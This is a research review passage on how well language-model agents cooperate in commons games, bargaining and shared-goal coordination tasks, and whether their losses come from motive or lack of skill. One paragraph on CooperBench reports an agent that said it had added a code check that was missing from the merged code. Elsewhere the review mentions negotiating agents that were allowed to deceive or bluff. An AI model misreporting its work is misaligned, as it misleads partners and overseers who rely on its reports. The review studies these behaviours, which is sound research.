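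An experimenter could separate the effects of the hint's two parts by giving one group only the sustainable limit, another only the question of what would happen if everyone did the same, and a third both. Some researchers now treat the hint as an aid to remove. *Theory of Scene*, a 2026 paper on coordination, uses GovSim without the hint or any conversation, but keeps the goal of maximizing one's own long-run harvest. Survival rates from that version are not comparable with those from the original.

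### Newer models and a computed reference

Newer models can still exhaust a commons. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve that refills naturally. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply and could not communicate or see what the others had withdrawn. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the maximum refill rate, but drew it down too far when demand was higher.

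When demand was 1.2 times that rate, requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the rate, so the agents asked for roughly everything they needed. By rounds 5 to 7, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, which later left the agents with less electricity.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two reference outcomes instead of running the agents with instructions to cooperate. One assumes a planner who maximizes the value of the whole group's electricity service, and the other assumes that each agent maximizes the value of its own. In both calculations, service one round later counted for 95% as much as service now, and the reserve survived. Selfishness combined with that much patience therefore doesn't explain why the agents depleted the reserve. Their results looked more like the calculation for selfish agents who care less about the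 future.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues claim only that the groups behaved *like* impatient optimizers. Agents who cared about later rounds but misjudged how the reserve refills could have behaved the same way. The calculation shows that the rules allowed a better outcome, but not that these models could have found it. An instructed run would help distinguish misjudgement from impatience.

### How much restraint is worth

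Willis and colleagues come closest to a full comparison of default and instructed runs, with their Selfish and Collective strategies for three games. They generated 9,216 strategies, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game, split evenly among four synonyms. For every mixture of attitudes and every group size, they drew 200 random groups and recorded their joint welfare. Because each strategy is a fixed program, no agent can lose track of the rules during a game.

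In the commons game, a stock starts at its capacity *K*. If the current stock is *S* and there are *n* players, a restrained player takes *S*/2*n* and an intensive one takes twice as much. If *S*′ remains after the harvest, the next round's stock is

*S*′ + 2*S*′(1 − *S*′/*K*),

up to a maximum of *K*.

When everyone shows restraint, the group takes half the stock, and the remaining *K*/2 grows back to exactly *K*. Over 20 rounds, the group collects 20 × *K*/2 = 10*K*. The best possible plan is restraint for 19 rounds followed by intensive harvesting in the last, which yields 9.5*K* + *K* = 10.5*K*. The worst is for everyone to harvest intensively in the first round, which yields *K* and destroys the stock. The welfare efficiency of constant restraint is therefore

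(10*K* − *K*) / (10.5*K* − *K*) = 9/9.5, or about 95%.

A program that always plays "restrain" thus gets within about five percentage points of the maximum without any calculation. By comparison, the 50% efficiency of Gemini's all-Collective groups of 64 looks very poor. Their total was 5.75*K*, a little over half of what constant restraint would have earned.

Gemini's Collective strategies were the only ones that often defected in the last round of the commons game, which is the group's best move there. But they also did so in the public goods game, where each contribution takes one point from the contributor and adds two to the group's total in every round. If everyone stops contributing in the last of 20 rounds, the group loses 5% of its possible gain. Gemini may therefore have been following a familiar rule about final rounds instead of working out what would raise the group's total.

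### Why Gemini's large groups fell short

One simple explanation would be that some of the Collective strategies always harvested intensively. With the rules above, a group in which 30% of players do this and the rest always show restraint reaches an efficiency of about 51%, close to Gemini's result. (If more than a third do it, the stock eventually dwindles to nothing.)

However, a fixed share of intensive players should do similar damage in small groups. Groups of four drawn at random from the same population would average about 54% efficiency. Gemini's groups of four did much better. Willis and colleagues report good results at that size for every mixture of its Collective and Selfish strategies. Efficiency was 91% in a related simulation with groups of four, where 84% of players ended up using Gemini's strategies. Something about Gemini's programs must have made them behave differently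 in larger groups.

Conditional strategies are a plausible cause. In the public goods game, Gemini's average Collective strategy was closest to a program that contributes only if all three other players did so in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's strategies were closer to one that contributes if at least one other player did. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. If each player lapses 1% of the time, three others all cooperate in 97% of rounds, but 63 others do so in only 53%. One lapse can then set off a chain of defections among players who all meant to cooperate.

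The prompt encouraged this kind of caution. It described the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems with no shared norms, and it included an instruction to make the strategy robust to a wide range of behaviour. A model writing a Collective strategy was not told that the strategy would play in an all-Collective group, so some of Gemini's 50% may reflect caution that a different prompt could have removed.

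But the evidence for this explanation comes from a different game. Willis and colleagues inspected the commons strategies and found that they mostly responded to the remaining stock, not to what the other players had done. A rule based on stock can also depend on group size by accident, because the capacity was set at four units per player. A program that harvests intensively whenever more than 20 units remain would never do so in a group of four, where the capacity is 16, but would usually do so in a group of 64, where it is 256. Inspecting Gemini's code could show whether it wrote such rules.

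The choice of synonym may also have contributed to Gemini's poor result. In the commons game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the Selfish set than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". If the quarter of strategies written for "collective" always harvested intensively and the rest always showed restraint, efficiency would be about 65%. This can't be the main reason for Gemini's result, since Claude and GPT had the same problem and still did well in all-Collective groups.

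Two further runs would narrow the possible causes. Telling the models that every player has a Collective strategy would test for mistrust, and dropping the strategies written for "collective" would test for the effect of the word. If efficiency stayed near 50% in both runs, it would be much more likely that the models cannot write a good rule for large groups.

### When everyone contributes

Restraint is nearly optimal in the commons game, but in Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, full cooperation is itself a mistake. With four players, at least two must contribute for everyone to receive the two points, and staying out is still worth one extra point. The possible totals for one round are:

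| Players who contribute | Joint welfare | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 86% |
| 4 | 8 | 71% |

When all four players contribute, efficiency is only (8 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 5/7, because the third and fourth contributors each give up a point without raising anyone's payoff. This is a coordination failure, since all four players want the best total but two of them should have stayed out. With 64 players and a threshold of 32, the efficiency of universal contribution is about 75%.

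How much of this loss counts as a lack of competence depends on what the players could have done. If the game lasted only one round and all four had to use the same rule, they could not decide who stays out. Their best option would be for each to contribute with about 77% probability, for an expected total of 8.6. Measured against that total, the loss from always contributing is only 0.6 points instead of 2.

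Over 20 rounds, players could do much better, because each learns after every round how many others contributed. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to decide whether to contribute until exactly half do, and then everyone repeats their last move for the rest of the game. Four players have a 6 in 16 chance of reaching that split each round, so they need fewer than three rounds on average. With 64 players, the chance of exactly 32 contributors is only about 10% per round, and the group would typically take half the game to settle. Players would also need to follow the same rule, which is a lot to expect of strategies written separately for unknown opponents.

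None of the models' Collective sets came near this, because their average strategy was close to always contributing. Mixed groups did better, reaching high joint welfare with about 40% Collective strategies for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens when users copy others who earn more. A population of 512 users started with a mixture of models and attitudes, played in groups, and tended to switch to the combinations that had earned higher payoffs. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

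| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In small groups, some Collective players mostly meet each other and earn enough to be worth copying. In groups of 64 that almost never happens, and selfish strategies take over. The 23% in the collective-risk game is about what a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. Claude and GPT had shown they could write strategies that preserve the commons in groups of this size, so a lack of ability did not cause the collapse to 15%.

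### Saving the group at the group's expense

The goals in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) are much closer to the wording that an instructed run needs. The agents' goal was either to "maximize your own energy" or to "maximize the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined". Five small models, of about four to nine billion parameters each, played for 30 rounds. Agents use energy for every word they generate, and larger models use more. They earn energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that runs out stays inactive until another agent donates some.

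| Model | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Rounds active, group goal | Earned per unit spent, own-energy goal | Earned per unit spent, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The instruction changed behaviour. Agents with the own-energy goal never donated, while Gemma spent 29% of its actions on donations under the group goal. Almost all agents' donations went to the two largest models, which stayed active for longer, but some donors ran out of energy.

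These donations were mostly a waste for the stated goal. Under the own-energy goal, the two largest models earned back only 0.55 and 0.38 units for each unit they spent, so the group would lose roughly 45 to 62 of every 100 units used to revive one of them. Agents could see one another's sizes, energy levels and recent results, so they had some of the information they needed to notice this. They seem to have taken helping the group to mean keeping its members alive. The prompt also presented survival as the agents' primary motivation in both conditions, so they still had reason to care about it under the new goal.

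Hansen and colleagues do not report the group's total energy, which is needed for W_C and W_D. The ratios in the table can't be used instead, because donations apparently count as spending for the donor but not as earnings for the recipient. Multiplying the reported averages gives an estimated income from exam questions of about 18,000 units per run under the own-energy goal and 14,000 under the group goal. This suggests that total energy was lower under the group goal, but the amount spent on generating words is unknown.

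A variant without the extra charge for large models gives a better estimate. No agent ran out of energy and nobody donated, so the group's total gain is what it earned minus what it spent. The averages imply a gain of about 13,800 units per run under the own-energy goal and 12,700 under the group goal. With only five runs per condition and large differences between runs, these are practically the same. Telling the agents to work for the group therefore brought no visible benefit when nobody needed rescuing.

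### Catching too little

Altruistic agents can also harm a group by leaving resources unused, and GPT-4o underused the fishery even without an altruistic prompt. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated villagers who must eat a fixed amount of fish every day and die if their balance becomes negative. Villagers can punish one another and vote on a shared policy, but nobody tells them how effort translates into catches or how fast the fish regrow. Each starts with a personal rule, which might be altruistic ("Fish only what you need to feed your family") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do").

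In a poor lake, where fish regrew slowly, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started with altruistic rules. In a rich lake, where the maximum sustainable catch was three times as high, smaller models often survived longer when they started with selfish ones. Their altruistic groups sometimes starved because they caught too little, even though the lake had enough fish to feed them. Gupta and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated the game with simple programs instead of language models, which suggests that it comes from the environment as much as from any quirk of the models.

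The effect was modest. In the rich lake, the mixture of altruistic and selfish agents explained about 2% of the variation in survival time, while the choice of model explained 28%. Survival time is counted only until the first villager dies, so one unlucky villager counts as a failure of the whole group. The altruistic rules prescribe restraint without mentioning joint welfare, which makes them closer to a procedure than to a goal. In a rich lake, an agent may perfectly follow the rule "Leave enough fish for others and future generations" while the group starves.

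Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found a similar pattern with leaders. They extended GovSim so that a leader proposes a harvesting policy, and they varied how much the leader valued its own reward relative to the others' average reward. "Prosocial" leaders valued both, while "Altruistic" leaders mainly valued the others' reward. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful harvested an average of 221 units over up to six rounds under a permanent Prosocial leader, compared with 182 under an Altruistic leader. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents harvested 173 and 137, respectively.

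The leaders' own catches help explain the gap. In the GPT-4o groups, Altruistic leaders took 3.0 units a round and Prosocial ones 4.9, when about 6.25 each would have been sustainable on average. An agent that ignores its own payoff does not maximize joint welfare, because the total includes that payoff. But the uncertainty around these averages is large, and the gap shrank to five units when Faulkner and colleagues allowed GPT-4o agents to deceive one another.

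## Results in bargaining

Unlike agents that share a fishery, which can usually see what is good for the group, negotiators have to learn it from each other because the best deal depends on what each side privately values. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* reports one of the few bargaining experiments with an instructed run, but it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date.

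### One number for the motive

In this version of Deal or No Deal, a single number sets each player's goal. If a player's items are worth *X* points to it and its partner's items are worth *Y* to the partner, the player's reward is

*X* + λ*Y*.

With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own points. With λ = 1, both receive the same reward, *X* + *Y*, so the negotiation becomes a common-interest task. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. The objects, private values and rules are the same in all three cases.

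GPT-4 pairs averaged only slightly more with λ = 1 (8.8 points combined) than with λ = 0, so nearly all of their loss counted as competence shortfall. However, the default run was not purely selfish, because its prompt told players to maximize their own score "while also ensuring that your partner will agree to the deal".

Failed agreements probably explain many of the points GPT-4 lost, though the averages don't separate them from poor deals. When the experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's cooperative games, leaving out those that scored zero, it averaged 11.3 points, more than GPT-4 itself. A weaker model would be unlikely to beat GPT-4 by imitating it unless many of the omitted games had ended without a deal.

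### How training raised the ceiling

Untrained GPT-3.5 reached agreement in only 6.8% of games under either goal. It invented items, forgot its own values and submitted invalid proposals. The table shows joint scores with λ = 1.

| Players | Average joint score (maximum 15) |
|---|---|
| Two copies of untrained GPT-3.5 | 0.7 |
| The same, with the best of ten other prompts | 1.2 |
| Untrained GPT-3.5 and a human | 4.6 |
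| Two copies of GPT-4 | 8.8 |
| Two copies of GPT-3.5 trained on GPT-4's games | 11.3 |
| Two copies of GPT-3.5 after self-play training | 12.1 |

Before training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.7, a competence shortfall of 14.3 points. After it trained on its own better games, it scored 12.1 and the shortfall fell to 2.9, although the rules and the players' information had not changed. An instructed ceiling is therefore a lower bound on what a model can learn to reach, and GPT-3.5 might have been able to learn to score even higher than 12.1. A search for better prompts would not have revealed this potential, since none of the ten alternatives scored above 1.2. The 0.7 figure is still more relevant for predicting how the model would perform if deployed without further training.

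Most of the improvement came from finishing games. In cooperative games, the share of messages with false or contradictory statements fell from 24% to 4%. Agents can't maximize a total that includes their own items if they forget what those items are worth, and forgetting remained a problem in later work. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar game and keeps reminding agents of their values, because base models otherwise drift from them in long dialogues.

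The results with human partners also show that a ceiling is a property of the whole group rather than of the model alone. People who shared the reward with GPT-3.5 helped it, for example by suggesting what to propose. When each side wanted its own points, people had less reason to help, and the model averaged only 0.8 points for itself.

### Pareto-optimal deals

A deal is Pareto optimal, or on the Pareto frontier, if neither side can gain unless the other loses. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a simple test case in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, while the second values A at 1 and B at 2.

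| Division | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint welfare | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 150 | 150 | 300 | No |
| All of A to agent 1, all of B to agent 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 | Yes |
| Everything to agent 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 | Yes |

Both agents would gain by trading from the equal split, even though it looks fair. The last division leaves no such trade, but its joint welfare is just as low, so Pareto optimality is a weaker standard than maximum joint welfare.

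With λ = 1, almost every deal the trained GPT-3.5 pairs made was Pareto optimal. They averaged 12.1 points over all games but agreed in only 91% of them, which implies about 13.3 points per deal. This is well short of 15 and close to the 13.2 points of an average Pareto-optimal deal. The pairs had learned to avoid deals that both could improve on, but apparently not to give each object to whoever valued it more.

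### An issue with nothing to dispute

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate an employment offer or a supplier contract by settling five issues with five options each. Each agent has a private table of points. The agents want opposite things on one issue, can trade two others because they weight them differently, and care little about a fourth. The fifth issue is compatible: the same option is best for both. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, so the experimenters could score every one and find the Pareto frontier exactly.

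Pairs drawn from two model families reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues compared these deals with the average of all deals that both sides would accept, meaning those that give each side at least 30% of its maximum.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
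| Missed the best option on the compatible issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The 0.7% is one deal out of 154. The agents recovered slightly more joint value than random choice would, but did no better on the other two measures.

The compatible issue tests competence inside an ordinary negotiation. Suppose that a job candidate and an employer both want the job to start in January. January is the better choice for each of them, whether they are selfish or generous. Only an agent willing to hurt itself to hurt its partner would prefer March. If the agents settle on March, that is therefore evidence of limited competence even in a default run, and the experimenter doesn't have to worry about whether they accepted an instruction to cooperate.

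It isn't conclusive evidence, though. The candidate might hide its preference for January so it can present January as a concession and ask for something in return. If the employer does the same, they may end up in March. Li and colleagues allowed agents to misrepresent their priorities in some negotiations, where the loss of joint value was 21.6%, and told them to be truthful in others, where it was 19.5%. The difference is small enough to be chance, so bluffing probably explains little of the loss, although agents told to be truthful may still withhold information.

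The agents may also have stopped too early. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, while programs that maximized their expected gain often refused. An agent that accepts the first tolerable package may never consider the start date, even if it could have worked out that both sides wanted January.

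When a model later took each negotiator's place and read the transcript, it recognized the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that models project their own priorities onto their partners. In one of their tests, a reader with the same priorities as the partner identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a reader with reversed priorities. But the two readers recognized the compatible issue about equally often (34.1% and 35.3%), so projection is a poor explanation for missing it. A better candidate is the incompatibility bias seen in human negotiators, who tend to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want. A single model did all of these readings, and another might do better.

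### Newer models and richer contracts

AgenticPay is a benchmark of 160 negotiations over shopping, taxi rides, food delivery and apartment rentals. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The price only moves money between buyer and seller, so it doesn't affect their joint surplus, but other terms can. If free returns are worth $8 to a buyer and cost the seller $3, including them adds $5 to the joint surplus whatever the price. The experimenters can therefore calculate the maximum joint surplus by choosing the best option for each term.

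Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations timed out, depending on the model. Deals captured only 57% of the maximum surplus for the weakest model and 67% for Gemini, the strongest. If failed negotiations and deals that leave either side worse off than no deal count as zero, the figures fall to 29% and 54%. Since timeouts were rare, harmful deals probably account for much of the drop. These deals also suggest limited competence, because a self-interested agent has no reason to accept a deal that leaves it worse off.

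*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found similar losses. Models that agreed at least 97% of the time captured between 52% and 69% of the available surplus.

Recent models sometimes negotiate well. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate multi-week supply contracts. When supply involved no randomness, the contracts were fairly efficient and some were Pareto optimal. But in one environment with highly variable prices, spoilage and delivery losses, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

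A simple script that lowered its demands as the deadline approached did better than the models, even though it also kept its information private. The limits that private information places on self-interested negotiators therefore can't explain all of the models' losses. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because Sajja and colleagues plotted its best results over many settings but averaged three runs for each pairing of models.

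### Telling agents what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling agents each other's priorities improves their deals. Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller in negotiations over a car, with ten terms such as price, model and warranty. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. A side scores 0 if it does no better than walking away and 1 if it gets its ideal deal. Because the two sides' ideals usually conflict, the best possible total is generally below 2.

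A second experiment also tested a trade plan, which required each agent to name something to concede and something to demand in return before making an offer. The reported averages appear to cover only completed deals, so the last column of the table counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Experiment and condition | Joint welfare per deal | No deal | Joint welfare per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
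| First, neither side informed | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| First, only the seller informed | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| First, both informed | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |
| Second, neither side informed | 1.100 | 5% | 1.05 |
| Second, both informed | 1.165 | 13% | 1.01 |
| Second, both informed, with trade plan | 1.159 | 20% | 0.93 |

Informing both sides made the completed deals slightly better. Counting failed negotiations, joint welfare rose a little in the first experiment and fell a little in the second, so the information had no clear benefit. The trade plan did not bring informed agents' deals closer to the Pareto frontier, and more of their negotiations failed.

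In their written reasoning, the agents often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but they usually gained little in return when they gave ground on those priorities. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents could model their counterparts but could not turn that knowledge into a strategy. The results fit this conclusion, and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, produced much the same pattern. However, the summary of priorities given to informed agents came with advice to use the other side's needs as leverage and to keep "maximum surplus for yourself". This stronger push towards selfishness may have cancelled some of the benefit of the new knowledge.

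An instructed run could separate these effects by giving both agents the same summaries and telling them to maximize the sum of their scores. If joint welfare stayed near 1.15 per deal, and a search of the possible contracts showed that much better ones existed, the agents probably could not plan a good exchange even when told to. If joint welfare rose well above 1.15, their original goals had been limiting it. The agents would need to know how the experimenters scale the scores, or they could not tell when one side's gain outweighs the other's loss.

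### What an instructed run would add

AgenticPay, *Mind or Message?* and the trading game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also lack a run in which both sides try to maximize joint welfare. In the trading game, two players spend coloured chips to cross a board, and each tries to maximize its own score. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, while one that fails earns nothing. The maximum joint score is 140 on every board.

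Models did poorly on boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not. For example, if the second player lacks one chip for the shortest route, the first player loses 5 points by giving it that chip, but the second player's score can rise from 0 to 75. A selfish player might refuse if it gets nothing back, but a player maximizing the total should always agree. An instructed run would show how many of these failures came from refusals and how many from not noticing the opportunity.

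Several studies have changed agents' motives without measuring an instructed ceiling:

- In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), "prosocial" agents that traded resources ended with an average value of 343.0, compared with 300.3 for "proself" agents, who more often delivered less than they had promised. These are traits and not a goal of joint welfare.
- *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) varied how much weight agents gave to others' rewards, much like λ. More selfish agents rejected more trades, but the study also raises the possibility that the prompts could not fully override the models' prosocial habits.
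- In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in a bidding game settled on the outcome with the highest joint welfare. The experimenters had told them to establish cooperation through low bids, so the prompt already contained the procedure.

Agents in AgenticPay must keep their preferences confidential, so experimenters adding an instructed run would have to decide whether to keep that rule. If they kept it, even agents willing to cooperate might be unable to find the best contract, and the calculated maximum could be higher than W*. If they lifted it only for the instructed run, they would change the agents' information as well as their goals. They could avoid both problems by allowing disclosure in both runs and then repeating both with secrecy.

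Bargaining tests should also measure how long the agents talk. During self-play training in Deal or No Deal, conversations became much longer when the players had a shared goal and shorter when they had selfish ones. Players with the shared goal often revealed their exact values. If delay makes a deal worth less, some of the gain from cooperation disappears. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore reports the share of the surplus that agents realize both before and after subtracting a penalty for delay.

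*Mind or Message?* would be especially easy to extend with a condition in which both agents are told to maximize total points, because the experimenters know the best deal in every scenario. In the existing results, agents captured the best option on the compatible issue in 23.4% of deals. If that figure rose to nearly 100% under the new instruction, the agents could evidently find the shared interest and had been guarding their preferences or settling too soon. If it stayed near 25%, the likelier explanation would be that they could not recognize a shared interest even when finding it would serve their goal.

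## Results in coordination tasks with a shared goal

In a common-interest task, the payoffs make all agents want the same outcome, without the extra instruction that negotiators need. Selfish and group-minded agents should therefore act alike, so the default run also serves as an instructed run, and the whole loss counts as competence shortfall. This holds only if the agents know that they share a goal, which depends on the prompt as well as the scoring.

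A failure in a shared-goal task shows that a group can waste welfare without any conflict of interest. If the same agents also fail in a social dilemma that needs the same skills, such as pooling information or dividing up roles, lack of skill is a plausible explanation for that failure too. But the agents may also have had selfish reasons, and some dilemmas need little coordination. For example, five fishing agents can each take ten tons without assigning any roles. Success in a shared-goal task is even less informative about a dilemma, because agents that work together well on a shared goal may still defect when they can gain by it.

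### Two programmers or one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 jobs based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each job consists of two features to add to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. The experimenters then merge the changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features. The experimenters had written joint solutions that pass every test, so success was possible in every job.

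In the control condition, a single agent implements both features, so it has nobody to coordinate with, like the fishery managers who had no rivals. If it succeeds where two agents fail, the model has enough coding skill to do the work, and the loss comes from dividing it.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 |
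| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 |

GPT-5 failed 52% of the jobs even when it worked alone, which is a limit of its programming ability. When two agents shared a job, the failure rate rose by another 20 percentage points. The agents could have avoided this increase despite having different information, because the rules let one agent send its feature description to the other and leave both features to it. The pair would then have done about as well as the single agent.

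These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably complete many more of the jobs alone. But they might still do worse when sharing the work, since the three models in the table that were best at programming lost the most points when they had to share it.

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs to find out why pairs failed. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, where one agent clearly announced its plan and the other carried on as though that work would not exist. Another 32% were failures of commitment. In one, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as never answering the question "Which approach would you prefer?" These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement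 about what went wrong, and a single run can have more than one problem.

Messages did not raise the success rate. On average, pairs completed 17.1% of the jobs when they could exchange messages and 17.6% when they could not, although some models used up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. Before the experimenters automatically repaired conflicting edits, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of jobs with messages and 13.9% without, but the repair removed this advantage.

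In one case, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines. To prevent a conflict, the agent responsible for the second option also added the first, but it reported the wrong default for that option, and its partner never corrected the mistake.

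The prompt may have encouraged this. Khatua and colleagues told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate "line-by-line", but not to check that the two features would work together. They also told each agent to implement its own feature, not to make both features pass. An agent that cared only about its own feature would want the merge to succeed but would have little reason to protect its partner's work, so CooperBench is almost, but not quite, a common-interest task. Telling both agents that they succeed only if both features pass would show how much of the 20-point loss comes from this gap in the instructions.

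### Facts that nobody passes on

In a hidden-profile task, which social psychologists devised in the 1980s, the facts that every group member knows favour a wrong answer. Each member also holds a fact that nobody else has, and the right answer becomes clear only when the group combines these facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) wrote or collected 65 such tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

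In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. All four know that a town beyond a bridge and another beyond a tunnel are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road up the hill. The leaders don't know that their information differs.

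All agents benefit from the right answer, so this is a common-interest task. In the control condition, a single agent receives all the facts. Across 15 models, single agents answered correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to pool the facts did so 30.1% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 98% alone and 67% in groups.

If motive is not the problem, telling the agents to cooperate should change little. Li and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

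| Condition | Correct answers after discussion |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 23% |
| Told to be cooperative | 20% |
| Told to be very cooperative | 24% |
| Told that members have different information | 37% |
| Told to share all information | 47% |
| All facts given to one agent (no discussion) | 73% |

The cooperative prompts made almost no difference, while the prompts about information helped considerably. This is consistent with agents failing to realize that the others might lack a fact. It doesn't completely rule out reluctance to share, since models in the zero-cost sharing study held back information even when told to maximize the group's revenue. The standard prompt also asked for replies of one or two sentences, which left little room to list every fact.

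Forcing agents to share their information gives stronger evidence about where the discussion breaks down. On 18 tasks, the experimenters attached everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. GPT-4.1 also reached 80% with a milder procedure, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason to doubt the leading option, for two rounds, before the group decided. It did so although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. This suggests that the agents could follow a good procedure even though they had not come up with one themselves.

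Human groups also have difficulty pooling what their members know. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they discuss shared facts much more than facts only one member knows. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people given all the facts reached 60.4%. Discussion therefore produced about 54% of the gain possible from full pooling, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks.

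### Agreeing on a strategy across a network

Agents in a larger group often cannot talk to everyone. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each could message only its neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds. They told every agent what result the whole network should produce. There were five tasks:

- choose the same value, 0 or 1
- elect exactly one leader
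- form pairs of neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain
- join one of a limited number of teams, so that no two neighbours are in the same team
- select coordinators so that every link between two agents includes at least one, with no coordinator to spare

The table shows how often three of the models solved each task.

| Model | Same value | One leader | Pairs | Teams | Coordinators |
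|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 55% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 12% | 5% | 22% |

Agents running GPT-4.1 mini almost always agreed on a single value but hardly ever sorted themselves into teams. Copies of one model tend to have the same idea, which helps when they all need to do the same thing but hinders them when neighbours must do different things. Electing a leader also requires one agent to act differently, but there the agents can use their unique names to follow a simple rule, such as choosing whoever comes first in the alphabet.

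Grötschla and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that agreeing on a strategy was an essential difficulty. Some groups agreed too late to carry out their strategy in the remaining rounds. In others, an agent chose a strategy in its private reasoning and followed it throughout without telling its neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, which usually helped but let mistakes about the network spread.

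In networks of 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost none of the tasks. A single wrong answer fails the whole group, so the individual agents may still have been fairly competent. If each agent independently got its part right 95% of the time, all 100 would do so in only 0.6% of runs. The share of agents that answered correctly would be a useful second measure.

### When identical agents choose alike

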